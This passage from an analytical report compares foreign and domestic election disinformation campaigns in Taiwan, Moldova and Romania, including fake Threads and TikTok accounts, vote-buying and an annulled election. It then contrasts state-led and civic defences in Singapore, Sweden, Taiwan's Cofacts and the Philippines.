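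Meta said it had removed the accounts, many of which its systems had already disabled. It said none had posted about the election and most had no followers. This fits the batch of 2,400, which may have been waiting for use or may have been ordinary spam, but it is hard to reconcile with the videos about Shen. Meta may have been describing only the batch, but outsiders cannot check this without a published list of the accounts.

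After the vote, Doublethink Lab reported its own set of suspected China-linked Threads accounts, most of them critical of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party. Posts from 100 of them drew more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). If Doublethink Lab is right about who ran them, only a small group of accounts with an audience mattered, and the longer government list may have drawn attention away from them.

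The police mostly found local people. By 16 November they had handled 251 cases of election disinformation, including smears and invented polls, and judicial authorities were pursuing 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) quotes a senior police official who said VPNs made it hard to tell whether the material came from China. Facebook fan pages also filled with posters praising Shen, their apparent target, and a rival politician took them as proof of paid trolls. That accusation could damage Shen too, whoever made the posters.

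Lin (2026), in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, reported that in three years nobody had used Taiwan's police procedure for confirming election deepfakes. Platforms have two days to remove a deepfake once police confirm it. A candidate targeted by a fake late in a campaign can respond faster with a press conference than with a forensic examination.

Taiwan's ruling party won 10 of the 22 mayoral and county posts, up from five in 2022, but conceded Taipei (Wu, 2026, *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*). Turnout was about 65 per cent (Sondagio, 2026, *Taiwan local elections 2026 results*), compared with roughly 60 per cent in the big cities four years earlier. An official had described accounts that posed as disappointed supporters of the party and said they would not vote. If these accounts were meant to keep the party's voters at home, there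 is no obvious sign that they succeeded.

The results cannot show that Taiwan's defences were the reason, because local issues dominated the campaign and voters often turn towards or away from a party for reasons unrelated to anything online. They also don't show that the operation had no effect. Shen lost by eight points, a large gap for fake accounts to have caused, but in Yunlin county the first count separated the two candidates by 173 votes. A campaign that changed 100 minds there could have come close to deciding the race without anyone being able to detect it.

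### Moldova, September 2025

Moldova, with about 2.4 million people, fought a foreign influence operation while it was under way, and much of the threat was bribery. Police said that in autumn 2024 a network run by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman in Moscow, had paid about 130,000 voters. A referendum on joining the EU passed that October by about 10,500 votes.

Journalists exposed much of the online campaign before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025. A BBC reporter went undercover in a network that offered about $170 a month for posts against the governing party. Its organisers taught recruits to write posts with ChatGPT, but warned them that too much AI would make the posts look less genuine. The BBC traced 90 TikTok accounts that had drawn more than 23 million views since January.

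In August a court also sentenced Evghenia Guțul, governor of the Gagauzia region, to seven years in prison for channelling Russian money to Shor's party. Six days before the vote, police carried out 250 searches and detained 74 people over an alleged Russian-backed plan for riots. Election officials barred two pro-Russian parties in the last days of the campaign over suspected illegal funding.

Moldova is outside the EU, so its officials could not use the Digital Services Act and had to ask platforms for help. Pavel Durov, the head of Telegram, said on election day that French intelligence had passed on requests to remove Moldovan channels before the 2024 vote. By his account, Telegram removed a few that broke its rules and refused a second list because almost all the channels on it were legitimate. French officials dismissed the story, and Durov was under criminal investigation in France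 at the time. If his account is true, it shows the risk that unpublished removal lists will include legitimate channels.

Moldova's governing party won 50.2 per cent of the vote and 55 of 101 seats, slightly less than in 2021. The case is strong evidence that a hidden network existed and that a small state can disrupt one, because reporters recorded the network's instructions and courts examined its money. It cannot show which measure worked, since Moldova used them all at once. It is also unclear how much the arrests and party bans directly helped the government's side. A defence that removes opponents from the ballot may win the election but reduce some voters' trust in it.

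### Romania, November 2024

Romania took the most drastic step of the three. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of the presidential election with 23 per cent of the vote. He had reported spending nothing on the campaign.

On 4 December the president declassified intelligence summaries. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote, and one TikTok user who had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. They compared the methods to those of Russian campaigns elsewhere but contained no direct proof that Russia ran this one. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off.

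The evidence looked more complicated after the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The party admitted paying for a campaign but said it had not meant to promote Georgescu. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone and should state the violations and the evidence precisely.

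TikTok removed networks of fake accounts that had promoted Georgescu, but it told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of the 25,000-account network, according to documents that a committee of the US House of Representatives published in February 2026. The committee's majority opposes European platform rules and chose which documents to highlight, but TikTok's statement still weakens Romania's case. Romanian prosecutors, however, charged Georgescu in September 2025 with offences against the constitutional order and described a Russian online campaign in more detail than the 2024 summaries had.

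Public evidence is strongest for undeclared money and weaker for Russian direction. There is almost none on how many votes changed, and the May 2025 rerun did not settle that question. With Georgescu barred from standing, another nationalist, George Simion, won 41 per cent in the first round and then lost to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. TikTok manipulation alone could hardly have produced that much support, although anger at the annulment may have added to it. The court's critics would have had a weaker case if it had published a full account of the payments.

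### Government-led and civic defence

Singapore relies mainly on the state. Its ministers sometimes issue a correction order within a day of a post appearing, and the government publishes its own rebuttals. This approach is fast and well funded, but it depends on Singaporeans' relatively high trust in their government. Most other governments in the region cannot count on similar trust.

Sweden gives the state a narrower role. Its Psychological Defence Agency, which opened in January 2022, identifies foreign influence campaigns, advises other public bodies and trains officials and journalists. It cannot order anyone to remove a post and does not deal with domestic opinion. Its first big test was a false story, popular on Arabic-language social media, that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children. The agency called it disinformation, but the story kept circulating abroad. The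 Swedish model protects free speech better than Singapore's, though nobody has measured its effect on what people believe.

Cofacts, a Taiwanese fact-checking service started by civic technology volunteers in 2016, works through a chatbot on LINE, the messaging app that most Taiwanese use. Users forward suspicious messages to the chatbot, which looks for a match in a public database. If it finds none, volunteers write replies that others can rate. Zhao and Naaman of Cornell Tech compared Cofacts with two professional Taiwanese services and found that the volunteers answered faster and were about as accurate. Cofacts also receives messages from private chats, which governments and outside researchers normally cannot see, but only when users forward them.

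Philippine fact-checkers are professionals, but their funding is less secure because much of it comes from Meta and foreign donors. VERA Files has built an AI tool called SEEK on its archive of fact-checks. The tool could shorten the wait for a fact-check when an old falsehood returns.

| | Speed | Trust | Cost and funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's correction orders | Sometimes within a day | Rests on trust in ministers | State budget |
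| Sweden's agency | Quick advice, slower public findings | Stays out of domestic debate | State budget, a staff of dozens |
| Cofacts | Immediate for known messages | Anyone can inspect and rate the replies | Low: volunteers, donations and grants |
| Philippine fact-checkers | Often hours or days | Professional standards, but partisans accuse them of bias | Moderate: platform payments and foreign grants |

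The Philippine government began building its own version in 2026. Chua describes a partnership between the presidential press office and major newspapers, followed by an Anti-Fake News Desk where people can report suspicious content. By May the office had referred several cases to the Justice Department. A press office exists to defend the president, so it is the wrong body to decide whether a story about the president's health is false. Newspapers that partner with it risk their reputation for independence.

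*Tackling the Disinformation Ecosystem* reports a survey of experts on the region in which wariness of government-led regulation was widespread, but 88 per cent thought the lack of oversight of social media platforms was damaging. The two kinds of defence could divide the work according to their strengths. Police, prosecutors and regulators can trace money, SIM cards and contractors, which volunteers cannot do legally, while newsrooms and volunteers can judge claims about politicians with more credibility than the politicians' own staff. A state that wants newsrooms and volunteers to keep doing this work could pay for it through an independent fund with grants fixed for several years, so that neither Meta nor the next president could end it with one decision.
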